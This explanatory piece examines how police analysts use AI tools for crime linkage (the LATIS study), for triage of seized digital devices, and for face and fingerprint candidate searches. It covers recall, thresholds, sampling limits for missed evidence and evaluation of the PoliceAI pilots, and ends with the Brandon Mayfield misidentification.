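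*How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts look for crimes committed by the same person. An analyst starts by studying a single crime, the index offence, in detail. They then list the behaviours that the offender seems likely to repeat and search the database for them. The analyst has to study each promising crime just as closely before judging whether one person may have committed both. They also consider distance, dates, time of day and the victim's age.

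The method assumes that each offender behaves consistently from one crime to the next and differently from other offenders. The second assumption is easier to forget. If half the offenders in the database attack from behind late at night, two such attacks are weak evidence of a single offender. If both attackers used the same odd excuse to start a conversation, that could be much stronger evidence.

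*Linking serial sexual offences*, a 2019 study led by Woodhams, tested both assumptions on 3,364 sexual crimes from five countries. The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), here the chance that a linked pair of crimes scores as more alike than an unlinked pair. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.86 at first, but only 0.79 for unsolved series that DNA had linked. One likely reason is that police solve some series because the crimes look alike, which makes solved cases an easier test than the unsolved ones that analysts mostly need help with.

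### From focus groups to LATIS

Before building anything, the researchers held focus groups with the NCA's analysts, who wanted an automated tool that showed how it reached its predictions and left the final decision to them. The request for transparency was too general to build from, so further workshops turned it into specific displays. The resulting tool, LATIS, is also meant to limit how much disturbing material analysts have to read.

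The analyst gives LATIS an index offence, and it returns other crimes in order of the estimated probability that the same person committed them. Each row shows the probability as a number and a bar, followed by five coloured cells:

- similarity in the method of offending
- geographical proximity
- closeness in date
- difference in time of day
- difference in the victims' ages

A deeper colour means that feature contributed more to the score. For a closer look, the analyst can select a few crimes and see them on a radar plot, which has one spoke per feature and shows how unusual each similarity is compared with the rest of the database.

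The analyst can also open a behavioural matrix, with a row for each selected crime and a column for each behaviour. A coloured cell means that the offender showed that behaviour. Analysts already made such tables by hand, and LATIS fills them in faster, without using the prediction model. The matrix usually has several dozen columns and sometimes over a hundred, so it opens in its own window.

The matrix is less independent of the method-of-offending score than it looks, though, because both are built on recorded behaviour. A crime that ranks high for its method will tend to show plenty of matching cells, so agreement between the two is weak confirmation. Gaps in the records can also distort both. *Enhancing Binary Encoded Crime Linkage Analysis Using Siamese Network* (Zhan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses a research version of the NCA's data, in which a zero can mean either that a behaviour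 did not happen or that nobody recorded it. A blank cell in the matrix may be just as ambiguous. And if analysts pick crimes for the matrix from the top of the ranked list, a crime that the model ranked 900th will not appear in it. NCA analysts can still look for such crimes in their usual databases on another screen.

### How often the ranking is right

*Tackling prolific offenders through crime linkage*, an undated University of Leicester policy brief by the tool's developers and an NCA co-author, reports that 95 of the 100 crime pairs their algorithm ranked highest were truly linked. That is impressive, but these were the easiest of a vast number of pairs, and the figure leaves out all the linked pairs ranked below them.

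Zhan and colleagues counted the missed links for their own model, which they do not present as the one in LATIS. Each crime in their data has 446 yes-or-no features, and about 91% of the entries are zeros. To reduce the proportion of zeros, experts merged similar features, so that a shopping mall car park and a sports complex car park became "car park". An NCA analyst with more than 20 years' experience drew up one set of groupings, forensic psychologists drew up another, and the team refined and combined them to produce five sets in all.

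The model's results depended heavily on the choice of grouping. The team tested it on 1,165 solved cases from 2021 to 2025, later than those it had learned from. These cases formed 678,030 possible pairs, of which 68 were linked. With the analyst's grouping, the model found 53 of the 68 (78%). With a refined version of the psychologists' grouping, it found only 29 (43%). That version raised the fewest false alarms, but there were still 97,013, over 3,000 for each true link it found.

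With errors on that scale, a ranked list makes more sense than a yes-or-no answer. But an analyst who opens LATIS with one index offence and reads the first 20 rows needs to know how often those rows include a true link when one exists. Neither of these figures measures that, so a unit considering such a tool should ask for that rate.

### Watching six analysts use it

Woodhams and colleagues ran their evaluation, published in July 2026, at the secure site where the analysts work. Three analysts and three senior analysts volunteered. After an online introduction to the tool, each worked through unfamiliar, real crime series in the same order and at their own pace. Four completed three series and two completed two, for a total of 16 sessions, most lasting between 75 minutes and two hours. The researchers cut the ranked list to 20 crimes, partly because analysts said they normally examine only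 the top of a list, and partly to fit everything on one screen for the eye-tracker. Two observers took notes, the software logged each use of the matrix, and the analysts filled in questionnaires after every session.

Across all sessions combined, the analysts looked most at the case identifier, then at geographical proximity, closely followed by method of offending. Woodhams and colleagues also report that method came ahead of geography within each session, so the order of those two matters little. The identifier is only a reference number, but analysts needed it to look up the full record in another system, so they were using LATIS largely as a well-sorted index to records they already trusted. Partway down the list they stopped reading the probabilities but kept looking at geography and method. They may have been looking for crimes that were scored too low, although eye-tracking data cannot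 confirm that.

The analysts opened the matrix 279 times, and in 260 of these they had selected a single crime to compare with the index offence. Woodhams and colleagues conclude that analysts treated the predictions as support and kept checking them with established methods. The logs are consistent with that conclusion, but they do not record what an analyst decided after viewing the matrix or whether it changed anyone's mind.

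The analysts' habits also differed widely. One opened the matrix 38 times in a session, while another opened it four times in the first session and once in each of the next two. Two of the six analysts accounted for more than three quarters of the time the window was open. The average opening shortened from 2.5 minutes in the first session to 1.7 in the second and 1.6 in the third. The researchers attribute this partly to growing familiarity, but their figures give that explanation little support. The overall average fell between the second and third sessions because the analyst who had kept the window open longest was absent from the third. Among the four analysts who completed all three sessions, the average rose from 1.2 minutes in the second to 1.6 in the third.

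In the questionnaires, analysts rated LATIS highest for being easy to use and learn. Their ratings of its usefulness were mixed, and they disagreed most about whether it made them more productive and whether they could work with it fluidly. They asked for small changes. Three wanted to hide matrix columns that did not interest them, and one wanted to grey out crimes already considered, so as not to lose the place when switching screens. A demonstration would not reveal that problem, because the tool is usually the only thing on the screen.

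During the study, participants noticed that the radar plot was showing wrong data, and the researchers had to discard their results on it. It is reassuring that the analysts were attentive enough to catch this. Senior managers had approved the design of the display, but approving a design does not involve checking the data it later displays. A chart that contradicts the row beside it is also much easier to spot than a linked crime missing from the list.

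The study did not measure whether anyone's decisions became more accurate, and no group worked without LATIS for comparison. Whether analysts like a tool does not show whether it improves their work. The researchers also ensured that every list of 20 crimes contained at least one that was linked to the index offence, though neither the analysts nor the observers knew this. The results therefore cannot show what analysts do when the tool misses the link. They might conclude that the offence was a one-off and stop looking, or they might choose the most plausible of 20 unlinked crimes. Experiments on automation bias have examined the second danger with faces and fingerprints. Zhan and colleagues' model missed at least a fifth of the links in later cases, so misses are unlikely to be rare in practice.

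### What an explanation can do

The five coloured cells in LATIS explain the score by showing what pushed a crime up the list, but not whether it belongs there. They are most useful when the analyst has information that the model lacks. If a high score rests mainly on distance, and the victim's account suggests a long-distance lorry driver, the analyst has good reason to discount the score.

One participant asked to remove features that were irrelevant to a particular case. The tool could do this by hiding the feature's column, which is harmless, or by recalculating the score without the feature. Recalculating gives the analyst a new, untested model, and analysts would be tempted to adjust it until their favoured crime came top.

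A model still needs to be checked even if the tool explains its results on screen. In 2023 the National Police Chiefs' Council published a covenant on AI whose principles include explainability and transparency. *Statistical Crime Linkage* (Judd, Tansell and colleagues, 2025) uses both principles to compare methods for linking romance frauds, in which a supposed partner deceives the victim for money. It treats a method as explainable if people can follow how it gets from input to output, and if small changes in the input produce small changes in the output. A method is transparent if outsiders can reproduce its results and test it for bias. Analysts cannot check any of this from a ranked list, so somebody else has to do it before they receive the tool.

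Judd and colleagues' 361 frauds also show why a display designed around one unit's work may not suit another's. The suspect's location was often missing, and the dates were generally unreliable or absent. A display built around geography, which the NCA's analysts relied on heavily, would have shown little about these cases.

### What investigators ask for, and what developers can build

Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement*, interviewed 12 investigators from three teams at a UK agency and extracted 827 distinct requirements. The investigators put accuracy before speed, and one defined accuracy as understanding context the way a person does. They wanted a short report of the reasons for each output and a confidence score, and one said the tool should indicate when it is uncertain. They also wanted the tool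 to keep up with changes in offending and government guidance, and to let them make decisions manually. Two named ease of use as the most important quality.

Some of these wishes conflict, but a good design can sometimes avoid this. Nowack and colleagues had their system process new data in the background while investigators did other things, so that a slower but more accurate model would not keep anyone waiting.

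The investigators also expected people to assess material that the software might misread, review its output, and update the categories it looks for, while data scientists monitored its performance. All this takes time, and a shortage of time was one of the main reasons for wanting a tool. Requiring an investigator to validate the output is realistic only once somebody has estimated how many hours that takes and made them available. Some participants were happy to explain their corrections so that the software could learn from them, but doing so may reduce their trust in it. Nowack and colleagues cite an experiment by Honeycutt and others in which people who gave a system feedback trusted it less, whether or not it had improved.

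Alrajeh, Nowack and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Dependent Goal Modeling for ML-Enabled Law Enforcement Systems*, describe the next stage of the same project, which concerns online sexual offending against children. They broke each goal into smaller ones until a single person or piece of software could be responsible for it. They kept only 30 of the 557 goals for the prototype, and assigned 15 to machine learning, 13 to ordinary software and two to investigators. Almost half of the goals assigned to software therefore needed no AI, and software that follows fixed rules is easier to test.

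Police and developers often wanted things at different levels of detail. Investigators used "high harm" to mean different things, so developers could not train a classifier on the term. The researchers, by contrast, had worked in fine detail, labelling the case files with 636 kinds of behaviour, but only 106 of these matched anything the investigators had asked for. Where a goal had no matching data, the team could label more, request more, or drop the goal. Very narrow goals left too few examples to learn from, and investigators found the results of very broad ones hard to trust.

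Some investigators also doubted that software could do parts of the job, because they would sometimes know the answer only by intuition. The team tried to separate real technical limits from a reluctance to see human judgement replaced. Both kinds of doubt are worth a follow-up question, since an investigator who cites intuition may be using information that is not in the data.

Disagreement can go deeper, to what should be built in the first place. The University of Oxford's *Police Scotland practitioners advocate for systemic overhaul in data science integration* summarises workshops that Kearney, Hron, Kosc and Zilka held with 40 practitioners from Police Scotland. The practitioners wanted more data science but distanced themselves from facial recognition and risk assessment, the uses that attract most outside attention. They asked for more reliable data, simple tools with documented limits,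 training, and a say from the outset. They also described a gap between leaders and the front line, where reliance on metrics had eroded officers' sense of autonomy. A developer who consults only the managers who sign the contract will not hear the front-line view.

Even thorough consultation will not produce a complete list of requirements at the start. In *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (2026), a case study of a text-classification project elsewhere in the public sector, most requirements emerged only after modelling had begun, from experiments, model outputs and the effort to fit the parts together. A contract that fixes every requirement on the first day will probably include some that are wrong.

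### A procedure for designers

1. **Observe.** Watch several analysts work through real cases, including some who work in very different ways. Note which other systems they open and what they copy from one to another.
2. **Map the decisions.** Name one person or program responsible for each, and prefer ordinary software where it is enough. Have several investigators apply any vague term to the same ten cases. If they disagree, settle the definition before anyone trains a model.
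3. **Design with the people who will use it.** Show them rough displays filled with real data, hear from front-line staff separately from their managers, and return to both once the first model has produced results.
4. **Keep a route to the same evidence that does not use AI.** This has to include a search as well as a way to inspect what the model found. Ask analysts to write down the behaviours they consider distinctive before they see the ranking.
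5. **Test on real cases, including ones where the tool fails.** Use some lists with no true link in them, have some analysts work without the tool, and record what each of them decides.

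## Letting software decide what gets examined first

LATIS ranks crimes in a database, and each crime stays there whatever its score. Triage software scores seized phones and laptops, or the images, footage and messages on them, and nobody might ever look at the items it ranks lowest.

### Ranking and discarding

A unit can use the scores to rank all the files or to discard those below a threshold. If the software only ranks, a mistake delays a discovery, but an illegal image ranked 9,000th is still there for an analyst who gets that far. To justify ranking, the unit only has to show that relevant material comes up sooner than it did before. The old order was often just the order of the files, which is easy to improve on.

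If the unit discards everything the software ranks below a cutoff, any relevant material ranked too low is permanently lost. The unit therefore has to show that very little relevant material falls below the cutoff on devices similar to the one being examined. It cannot show this with a supplier's average across many test sets, or by checking that the images above the cutoff look relevant.

An analyst who stops partway down a ranked list and closes the case has in effect discarded the remaining items, so it is better to choose the cutoff deliberately and record it.

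Letting software discard material is justified where the alternative is no examination at all. Units already leave material unexamined when they run out of time. An analyst who looks at 5,000 of 200,000 images in file order can expect to see one in 40 of the relevant ones, and even a mediocre classifier would do better. But when software clears a phone, the phone counts as examined and leaves the backlog, where somebody might otherwise have asked about it.

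Some designs in other fields have the software pass certain items to a person instead of deciding on them itself. *Resolve, Clear, or Defer* (2026), which concerns software that finds animals in ecological images, leaves some items for an expert and measures a "false clear rate", the share of real animals that the program wrongly removed as background. *EGAMA-RC* (2026) does much the same for malicious software, routing each sample to automatic acceptance, review, escalation or a flag for novelty, and counting the malware it accepted as harmless. A police unit should ask its supplier for the equivalent figure, the share of all relevant items that the tool discarded without anyone looking at them.

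### Agreeing the question

Triage begins with the choice of what to seize, before anyone runs any software. In July 2026, University College London published research on how UK investigators make that choice. According to Entrepreneur United Kingdom, the study found that uncertainty over which devices matter drives a culture of seizing everything, and recommended that senior officers and forensic specialists agree a digital strategy at the outset. Digital Forensics Magazine's *DFM News Roundup* (2026) adds that the study pointed to a need for defensible selection criteria and auditable decisions before extraction begins.

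UCL has also led a project with the Metropolitan, Nottinghamshire and West Midlands forces towards a digital tool that would help front-line officers triage devices at the scene. According to the College of Policing, the plan was to observe searches and interview the people involved, from non-specialist officers to criminal lawyers. Such a tool could be useful, because *A Ronin Without a Master*, a study of police officers in England and Wales, found that their ability to identify digital sources varied and that some struggled to define digital evidence at all. *Abusing the Internet of Medical Things* (2026) warns that connected medical devices may never reach a laboratory, and ranking software cannot prioritise a device that officers leave behind.

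A usable question names a person, an act and a period. "Did the owner send indecent images to anyone between January and June, and to whom?" directs the analyst to particular apps, dates and contacts, whereas "Examine this phone" gives no basis for ranking. *The Role of Vehicles in Digital Forensic Investigations* (2026) describes a procedure for cars that would suit most devices. The team starts from the incident question and lists every possible source, including paired phones and cloud accounts. It leaves out or delays any source it cannot examine safely and lawfully. It ranks the rest by how relevant they are, how soon their data might disappear, and how accessible, intact and useful for corroboration the data are. The team also records its assumptions so that someone can revisit the order if one proves wrong.

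Forms and scores do not replace this conversation. Many forces have used a risk assessment called the Case Prioritisation Matrix to rank requests for examination. A study of 35 forces between 2012 and 2022 found that it slowed both analysts and officers by giving them extra work, according to the University of Exeter's *“Ineffective” organisation of police digital forensics slowing down investigations*.

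### Choosing what to search for

Next, the analyst turns the question into things software can find. For the suspect's phone, that might mean a hash search for known images, a classifier for new ones, and a search of messages for offers to trade. The analyst should also search for evidence of an innocent explanation. If the owner says a group chat saved the pictures automatically, the analyst should check the app's download settings and whether anyone opened the files, and look for messages asking the sender to stop.

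What counts as one item also matters. Software can find 95% of the relevant images and still fail completely for one child, if the 5% it misses are all the images of that child. With messages, a tool might flag a single line, "yes, tomorrow", which means nothing without the 30 lines around it. Whole conversations are usually a better unit to rank and review, although they take longer to read.

### Setting the threshold

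Suppose a suspect's phone and laptop together hold 200,000 images, of which 400 are relevant. The numbers are invented, but the volume is realistic. *Inspection into how well the police and other agencies use digital forensics*, a 2022 report by the police inspectorate HMICFRS, noted that some phones could store 130,000 images.

At the unit's usual threshold, the classifier has a recall of 95%, so it flags 380 of the 400 relevant images. It also wrongly flags 2% of the 199,600 irrelevant images (its false positive rate), which adds 3,992. The analyst therefore has 4,372 images to view, of which 8.7% are relevant. The other 20 relevant images are among the 195,628 that the software did not flag.

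A supplier could truthfully describe this classifier as 98% accurate, but a program that flagged nothing would be 99.8% accurate because nearly all the images are irrelevant. Test sets with equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant items avoid this problem but reveal little about the workload on a real device. *When Benign Is Unverified* (2026) examines software that searches a computer's memory for malware, for which developers routinely report accuracy of around 99% on balanced data. It reproduces that figure on a public dataset but argues that such results assume each machine is labelled correctly, which people seldom check. An ordinary set of triage rules often gave a supposedly clean machine the second-highest of four risk ratings.

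The unit can choose a different threshold. Here are three possible settings for the same 200,000 images, again with invented error rates:

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Images to view | Relevant images found | Relevant images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 1% | 2,316 | 320 | 80 |
| Middle | 95% | 2% | 4,372 | 380 | 20 |
| Low | 99% | 10% | 20,356 | 396 | 4 |

The choice of threshold depends on how many more irrelevant images an analyst must view to find each additional relevant one. Moving from the high threshold to the middle one means viewing 1,996 more irrelevant images to find 60 more relevant ones, or about 33 for each. Moving from the middle to the low one means viewing 15,968 more to find 16, or almost 1,000 for each. If missing a relevant image is 49 times as bad as viewing an irrelevant one, the ratio used as an illustration earlier, the middle threshold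 is the best of the three. At two seconds an image, reviewing the images it selects takes about two and a half hours, compared with more than eleven for the low threshold.

The ratio depends on what the investigator needs. If 320 images are enough for a charge, the next 60 may change little. But if one of them shows an unidentified child who may still be at risk, eleven hours of work is justified. A unit should therefore set a threshold for each type of question, using results from old cases that its analysts have examined in full.

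An analyst can reasonably lower the threshold partway through a case, for instance after finding something relevant just below it. Raising it because the list is too long is sometimes unavoidable, but the case record should describe this as a decision about resources.

### Reviewing what the software flags

In the example, the analyst sees more than ten irrelevant images for every relevant one. Grouping near-identical images saves time, and so does starting with the highest-scoring ones, because early finds may give the investigator something to act on. The analyst still needs to view the lowest-scoring flagged images, because the threshold was set to give 95% recall on the assumption that someone would view all 4,372.

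Analysts can also use each confirmed image to decide where else to search. Pictures taken within the same minute, stored in the same folder or sent by the same contact are worth checking whatever their scores. Checking them is often the quickest way to find what the classifier missed, because it relies on information the classifier doesn't use.

### Sampling the rest

The analyst doesn't know that the software missed 20 images, or even that there were 400 to find. The 95% recall was measured on other cases. To estimate recall in this case, someone has to examine a random sample of the images the software passed over.

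Say the analyst views 3,000 of the 195,628 unflagged images, which takes an hour and 40 minutes. Each missed image has about a 1.5% chance of being in the sample, so the chance that all 20 stay out of it is

(1 − 3,000/195,628)²⁰ ≈ 0.73

About 73% of the time, then, the analyst finds nothing, even though the missed images are there.

How many missed images could a clean sample conceal? Let p be the share of unflagged images that are relevant. If p is small, the chance that a random sample of n images contains none of them is roughly (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual convention is to look for the value of p at which a clean sample would happen only 5% of the time:

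(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, if a random sample of n items contains no relevant ones, then at 95% confidence the share of relevant items in the whole pile is at most about 3/n. For a sample of 3,000 images that is 0.1%, and 0.1% of 195,628 is about 196 images. The classifier found 380, so its recall on these devices could be as low as 380 ÷ (380 + 196), or 66%.

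An analyst who reports that "a check of 3,000 further images found nothing" should also give the limit of 196. Without it, most readers will take the statement, though true, to mean that hardly anything is left.

If the sample does contain one relevant image, the best estimate is that about 65 remain in the pile, and the upper limit rises to about 309. The image itself is more useful than either number. The analyst should work out why it scored low and search for others like it.

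A bigger sample gives stronger evidence but takes longer to view. To show that recall was at least 90%, the analyst would need to find no missed images in a sample of about 14,000, more than three times as many as the classifier flagged. Because the classifier did miss 20 images, a sample of that size would include at least one of them about 77% of the time, so the analyst probably couldn't show this. Viewing the sample would take nearly eight hours, which may be worthwhile in a few grave cases.

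For routine work, combining samples across cases makes more sense. Sampling 3,000 images from each of twenty similar cases gives 60,000 images, and if none were relevant, the average device of this size would have at most about ten missed images. One device could still have 200, so the combined result is better evidence about a unit's general practice than about a particular suspect.

All these limits assume that the sample is random and that the analyst recognises a relevant image on sight. The first 3,000 files in a folder are not a random sample, because people take and save pictures in batches. Checking extra images just below the threshold is a good way to find borderline misses, but the analyst should count those separately because they don't represent the rest of the images below it.

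The same applies to whole devices. *Efforts to speed up police digital forensic analysis must be more efficient* (2020) describes a study in which introducing triage substantially reduced the number of items that forces sent to laboratories. Triage is meant to reduce that number, but it would fall whether the devices held back were useless or important. Dana Wilson-Kovacs, who led the study at the University of Exeter, recommended regular evaluation of how forces triage. A simple evaluation would be to fully examine 30 cleared phones chosen at random. If none held anything relevant, up to about 10% of all cleared phones still might. With a sample of 300, that limit falls to 1%.

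### Deciding when to stop

One digital forensic investigator told Computer Weekly that the most stressful part of the job was "knowing when to stop". Agreeing a stopping rule at the start relieves some of that stress. For example, the analyst could stop once the evidence answers the question, every flagged item has been viewed, and a random sample of the remaining items puts the number of possible misses below a limit the investigator accepts. In a large case, that limit may be higher for a minor suspect than for the main one.

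A long run of irrelevant images is a weak reason to stop reviewing a ranked list. It shows that images with middling scores are mostly irrelevant, but relevant material of a kind the classifier was not trained on may have very low scores and appear thousands of places further down.

Having a suspect is another weak reason to leave traces unanalysed. *Decision-making at the crime scene*, a literature review, describes Swiss research by Bitzer and colleagues, who found that the analysis rate for biological traces dropped once a suspect had been identified. This saves laboratory time if the suspect is the right one, but otherwise the unanalysed traces may be the ones that would have revealed the mistake. Software that ranks evidence by how well it fits the current theory would strengthen this habit.

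### How relevant material gets missed

Random sampling reveals common errors but often misses rare ones. Several kinds of error are predictable enough that an analyst can look for them directly.

A classifier does best on pictures like those its developers trained it on. Screenshots of video calls, drawings and pictures embedded in documents may all score low. Some files get no score at all because the software cannot open them, and the analyst should ask how many there are before treating the unflagged files as searched. The analyst can also test the classifier on images that a hash search has already identified. If the phone holds 150 of them, the test is what share the classifier flagged. A low share is a clear warning, but a high share may overstate how well the classifier works, because its developers may have trained it on the police collection that the hashes came from.

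**Slang and minority languages.** A search for drug deals will miss a seller who calls the product "tickets". For voice messages in another language, the software may have to transcribe, translate and then search, and errors accumulate. If each step preserves 90% of the relevant messages, the three together preserve about 73%. Police Professional reports a warning from PROBabLE Futures researchers that systems in a chain can inherit and compound one another's errors.

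Counting results by language can show where the tool may be missing material. If a phone holds 4,000 messages in one language and the tool flagged none of them, somebody who speaks that language should read a sample. A person may also notice things the software was never asked to look for. Edward Dixon, whose company Rigr AI sells tools for this work, told Entrepreneur United Kingdom about a recording in a language that investigators could not identify. The case stalled until someone recognised a second language in the recording. Because of that, the case went to another country, where local officers recognised the setting.

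Software that searches for evidence of guilt can find all of it and still mislead, because it can miss material that clears the suspect. A search for drug deals may find every sale that a teenager arranged but none of the messages in which an older dealer threatened to hurt the teenager's family. Missing those threats would not lower the tool's recall, because it would count them as irrelevant. A random sample exposes the gap only if the reviewer knows to look for both kinds of evidence. The defence can also suggest search terms, and the analyst should compare the results with those of the first search. Checking for both will matter more if forces come to rely on software for disclosure, as the UK government's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* proposes.

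**Feedback from earlier searches.** Developers often retrain a classifier on images that analysts have confirmed. If analysts only view what the classifier flags, the new training data will include none of the images it missed. Recall measured on the confirmed images will rise while the classifier continues to miss the same kinds of picture. Device triage can develop the same problem. If a unit examines mostly phones from one type of case, most of its finds will come from that type, and a model trained on those finds will prioritise similar phones. The remedy is to examine some low-scoring items at random, add the results to the training data, and record how the unit found each item.

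### What recent deployments have measured

The public evidence from British policing is mostly about speed. The UK government launched PoliceAI in June 2026, and its *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime* gives two results from early trials. In a kidnapping case, software reviewed 800 hours of footage in three hours, which led to an early guilty plea. In another case, software instantly translated data equivalent to half a million e-books, which led to an arrest. The policing minister called the trial results "really extraordinary" in the government's *Policing Minister on the launch of PoliceAI*.

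Reviewing 800 hours of footage in three hours is about 267 times faster than watching it at normal speed. That is a real benefit in a kidnapping, where hours can matter a lot. But the figure measures only the time saved, not what the software missed. The guilty plea shows that the footage it found was persuasive. A plea also tends to end the examination, so nobody has much reason to watch the rest.

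An officer could check what the software had passed over in five hours by watching 300 randomly chosen one-minute clips. The 800 hours contain 48,000 such clips. If none of the 300 showed anything relevant, then by the rule of three, up to about 480 of the clips could still contain relevant footage. That is a loose limit when a two-second glimpse of a number plate may decide a case, so the officer should also watch all the footage from the cameras and times that matter most.

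The same applies to messages. IBTimes UK's *UK Police Used AI to Dig Through 1.4TB of Evidence* reports that detectives in one case used Nectar, a system supplied by the American company Palantir, on about two dozen phones. It let them read and translate more than 100,000 messages in a day. That speed does not indicate how many translations were wrong or how many important messages nobody noticed. *Police.AI*, from the defence and security think tank RUSI, observes that government projections present AI in policing mainly as a way to save resources, so it is not surprising that the trials report their results in hours.

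Object recognition software, which searches CCTV for things such as a red van or a person with a rucksack, has received more careful attention. The College of Policing's *Evaluation of object recognition software in policing* sets out a study, planned for January to April 2026, of three forces that each use the software differently. The design includes case studies of real investigations, an account of how each force introduced the software, and a cost-benefit analysis. The cost-benefit analysis includes the time it takes to load footage, which suppliers' demonstrations can easily leave out. The researchers also planned to develop standard measures for later evaluations. The plan covers costs, efficiency and effects on operations, but it does not list missed detections as something to count. Without them, a cost-benefit analysis would include the hours officers save by not watching footage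 but leave out the suspects the software failed to flag.

A companion project, the College of Policing's *Review and process evaluation of AI digital investigation tools*, covers software that processes, links and organises digital evidence. The College acknowledges that most of the forces' own evaluations suggest productivity gains and that more robust evidence of impact is needed. The project would compare the tools' capabilities and costs and produce options for a later impact evaluation.

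One reason to use classifiers on child-abuse images is to spare staff from seeing them, a benefit that doesn't require perfect recall. The National Police Chiefs' Council's *New AI centre to free up frontline time, speed up justice* lists technology to identify and categorise such images among PoliceAI's current projects, but gives no accuracy figures. A force can reasonably use a classifier of unknown recall to decide which images its analysts view first. Before using one to exclude images from review, the force should measure its recall on the force's own closed cases, separately for new images and for those already in police collections.

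PoliceAI could collect better evidence in the large pilots it plans for up to ten forces over 2026–27. Officers in the pilots will use software to triage, disclose and summarise digital evidence. The government promises independent tests of the models for accuracy and bias. It also plans to extend the tools to all forces in 2027, which leaves little time to act on a bad result.

The pilots could measure missed evidence with modest extra work. In a random tenth of cases, a second analyst who has not seen the software's results could examine the material by the force's usual methods. The researchers would then compare the two sets of finds, including anything that helped the suspect, and have a third person settle disagreements. The comparison would also show what the software found that the second analyst missed. In cases too large for a full second examination, the researchers could check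 a random sample of the unflagged material and report the upper limit of their estimate of missed evidence alongside the hours saved.

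## Comparing faces and fingerprints from a machine's candidate list

An analyst can usually tell whether a flagged photograph is illegal by looking at it. Judging a candidate from a fingerprint or face search is harder, because the software picked it out of millions for its resemblance to the print or face the police are trying to identify. A wrong match also does more damage, because it links the wrong person to the crime.

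### How a search produces its list

Gibb and Riemen (2023), in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, describe how a fingerprint search works. (AFIS stands for automated fingerprint identification system.)

1. An examiner decides whether the mark is clear enough to search, turns it upright and, if the ridges make it obvious, tells the system which finger or part of the palm it came from.
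2. The software, the examiner or both encode the mark by plotting its minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits. A fully rolled print can have 40 to 100 of them, and a crime-scene mark usually has far fewer.
3. The software compares the arrangement of minutiae with those of the stored prints and returns the highest scorers in rank order.
4. The examiner compares the mark by eye with the candidates, typically the top 10 to 20.
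5. If none of them matches, an examiner can encode the mark differently and search again.

To compare two prints, the examiner starts from a distinctive group of minutiae in the mark, looks for the same group in the candidate's print, and follows the ridges outwards to see whether the surrounding detail also matches. One genuine difference rules the candidate out. Much of the skill is in judging whether an apparent difference is genuine or comes from pressure, smearing or the surface the mark was left on.

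A face search starts from a probe, the image of the unknown person. A neural network turns the probe into a list of numbers. Its developers trained it to produce similar lists for photographs of the same person. The software then looks for the stored faces with lists closest to the probe's. An examiner can see which minutiae fingerprint software used, but not which parts of a face produced a given similarity score.

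Some systems return a fixed number of candidates, so the analyst always has faces to look at, even if they are all poor matches. Others return only candidates above a threshold. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, note that face searches often return dozens or hundreds of candidates, and that many systems show a confidence score and biographical details beside each one.

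In studies that Stewart and Kukucka cite, professional face examiners made errors about 30% of the time in simulated searches, even though the images were better than those in most investigations. Many people who run real searches are not examiners. Across seven US government agencies, untrained users had run nearly 60,000 face searches.

### Why large databases produce lookalikes

Suppose, using invented numbers, that police search 10 million stored faces for a match to a face from CCTV. At the chosen threshold, the software has a false match rate of one in a million, meaning that it wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons. There is a 50% chance that the database holds a photograph of the person in the CCTV image, and if it does, the software finds it 95% of the time.

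expected false candidates = 10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10

expected true candidates = 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475

share of candidates who are the right person = 0.475 ÷ 10.475 ≈ 4.5%

Over many such searches, only about one candidate in 22 is the right person. The right person is missing from the list in 52.5% of searches, but the list is almost never empty. If false matches occur independently, only about one search in 22,000 returns no false candidates.

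The same software gives very different results on databases of other sizes:

| Faces in the database | False candidates expected | Share of candidates who are the right person |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 83% |
| 1 million | 1 | 32% |
| 10 million | 10 | 4.5% |
| 100 million | 100 | 0.5% |

A larger database is also more likely to include the person, but even if the police knew that the person was among the 10 million, the share would rise only to 8.7%. The scores help more, because the right person will usually outrank the lookalikes. But the right person is on the list in only 47.5% of searches, so the top candidate cannot be right more often than that.

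The examiner therefore has to be very good at rejecting lookalikes. An examiner who accepts 90% of true candidates and 5% of false ones would make about 0.43 correct identifications and 0.5 wrong ones per search, so more than half of the identifications would be wrong. If the examiner accepted only 1% of false candidates, about 81% of the identifications would be right.

In fingerprint examination, a close non-match is a very similar print from a different person. *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019* (Bécue and Champod, 2022) describes an experiment in which Li and colleagues searched 245 simulated partial marks against the prints of almost 7 million people. About 15% of the searches produced a close non-match among the first 100 candidates.

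Examiners can find close non-matches very hard to reject. When Koehler and Liu gave two of them to 135 agencies in China, 15.9% wrongly declared a match on one and 28.1% on the other, according to Bécue and Champod. The false positive rate in a large FBI study of examiners' accuracy was 0.1%, but that is an average over hundreds of pairs of varying difficulty, while Koehler and Liu chose two pairs that were likely to mislead. A bureau that quotes the FBI average should note that searching a large database selects for pairs like Koehler and Liu's.

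### Brandon Mayfield

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image of it to the FBI, whose search returned 20 candidates. An examiner concluded that one of them, an Oregon lawyer named Brandon Mayfield, had left the mark. A second examiner and a unit chief agreed. In April the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative, but the FBI said it was "absolutely confident" and arrested Mayfield on 6 May. On 19 May an expert appointed by the court also attributed the mark to Mayfield. The same day, when Mayfield had been in custody for almost two weeks, the Spanish police announced that the mark belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud.

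The US Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General investigated the error and published its findings in 2006. Daoud's prints were not in the database, so the search could not have found the right man. Instead it returned an unusually close non-match. Ten points in the mark were consistent with the prints of both men.

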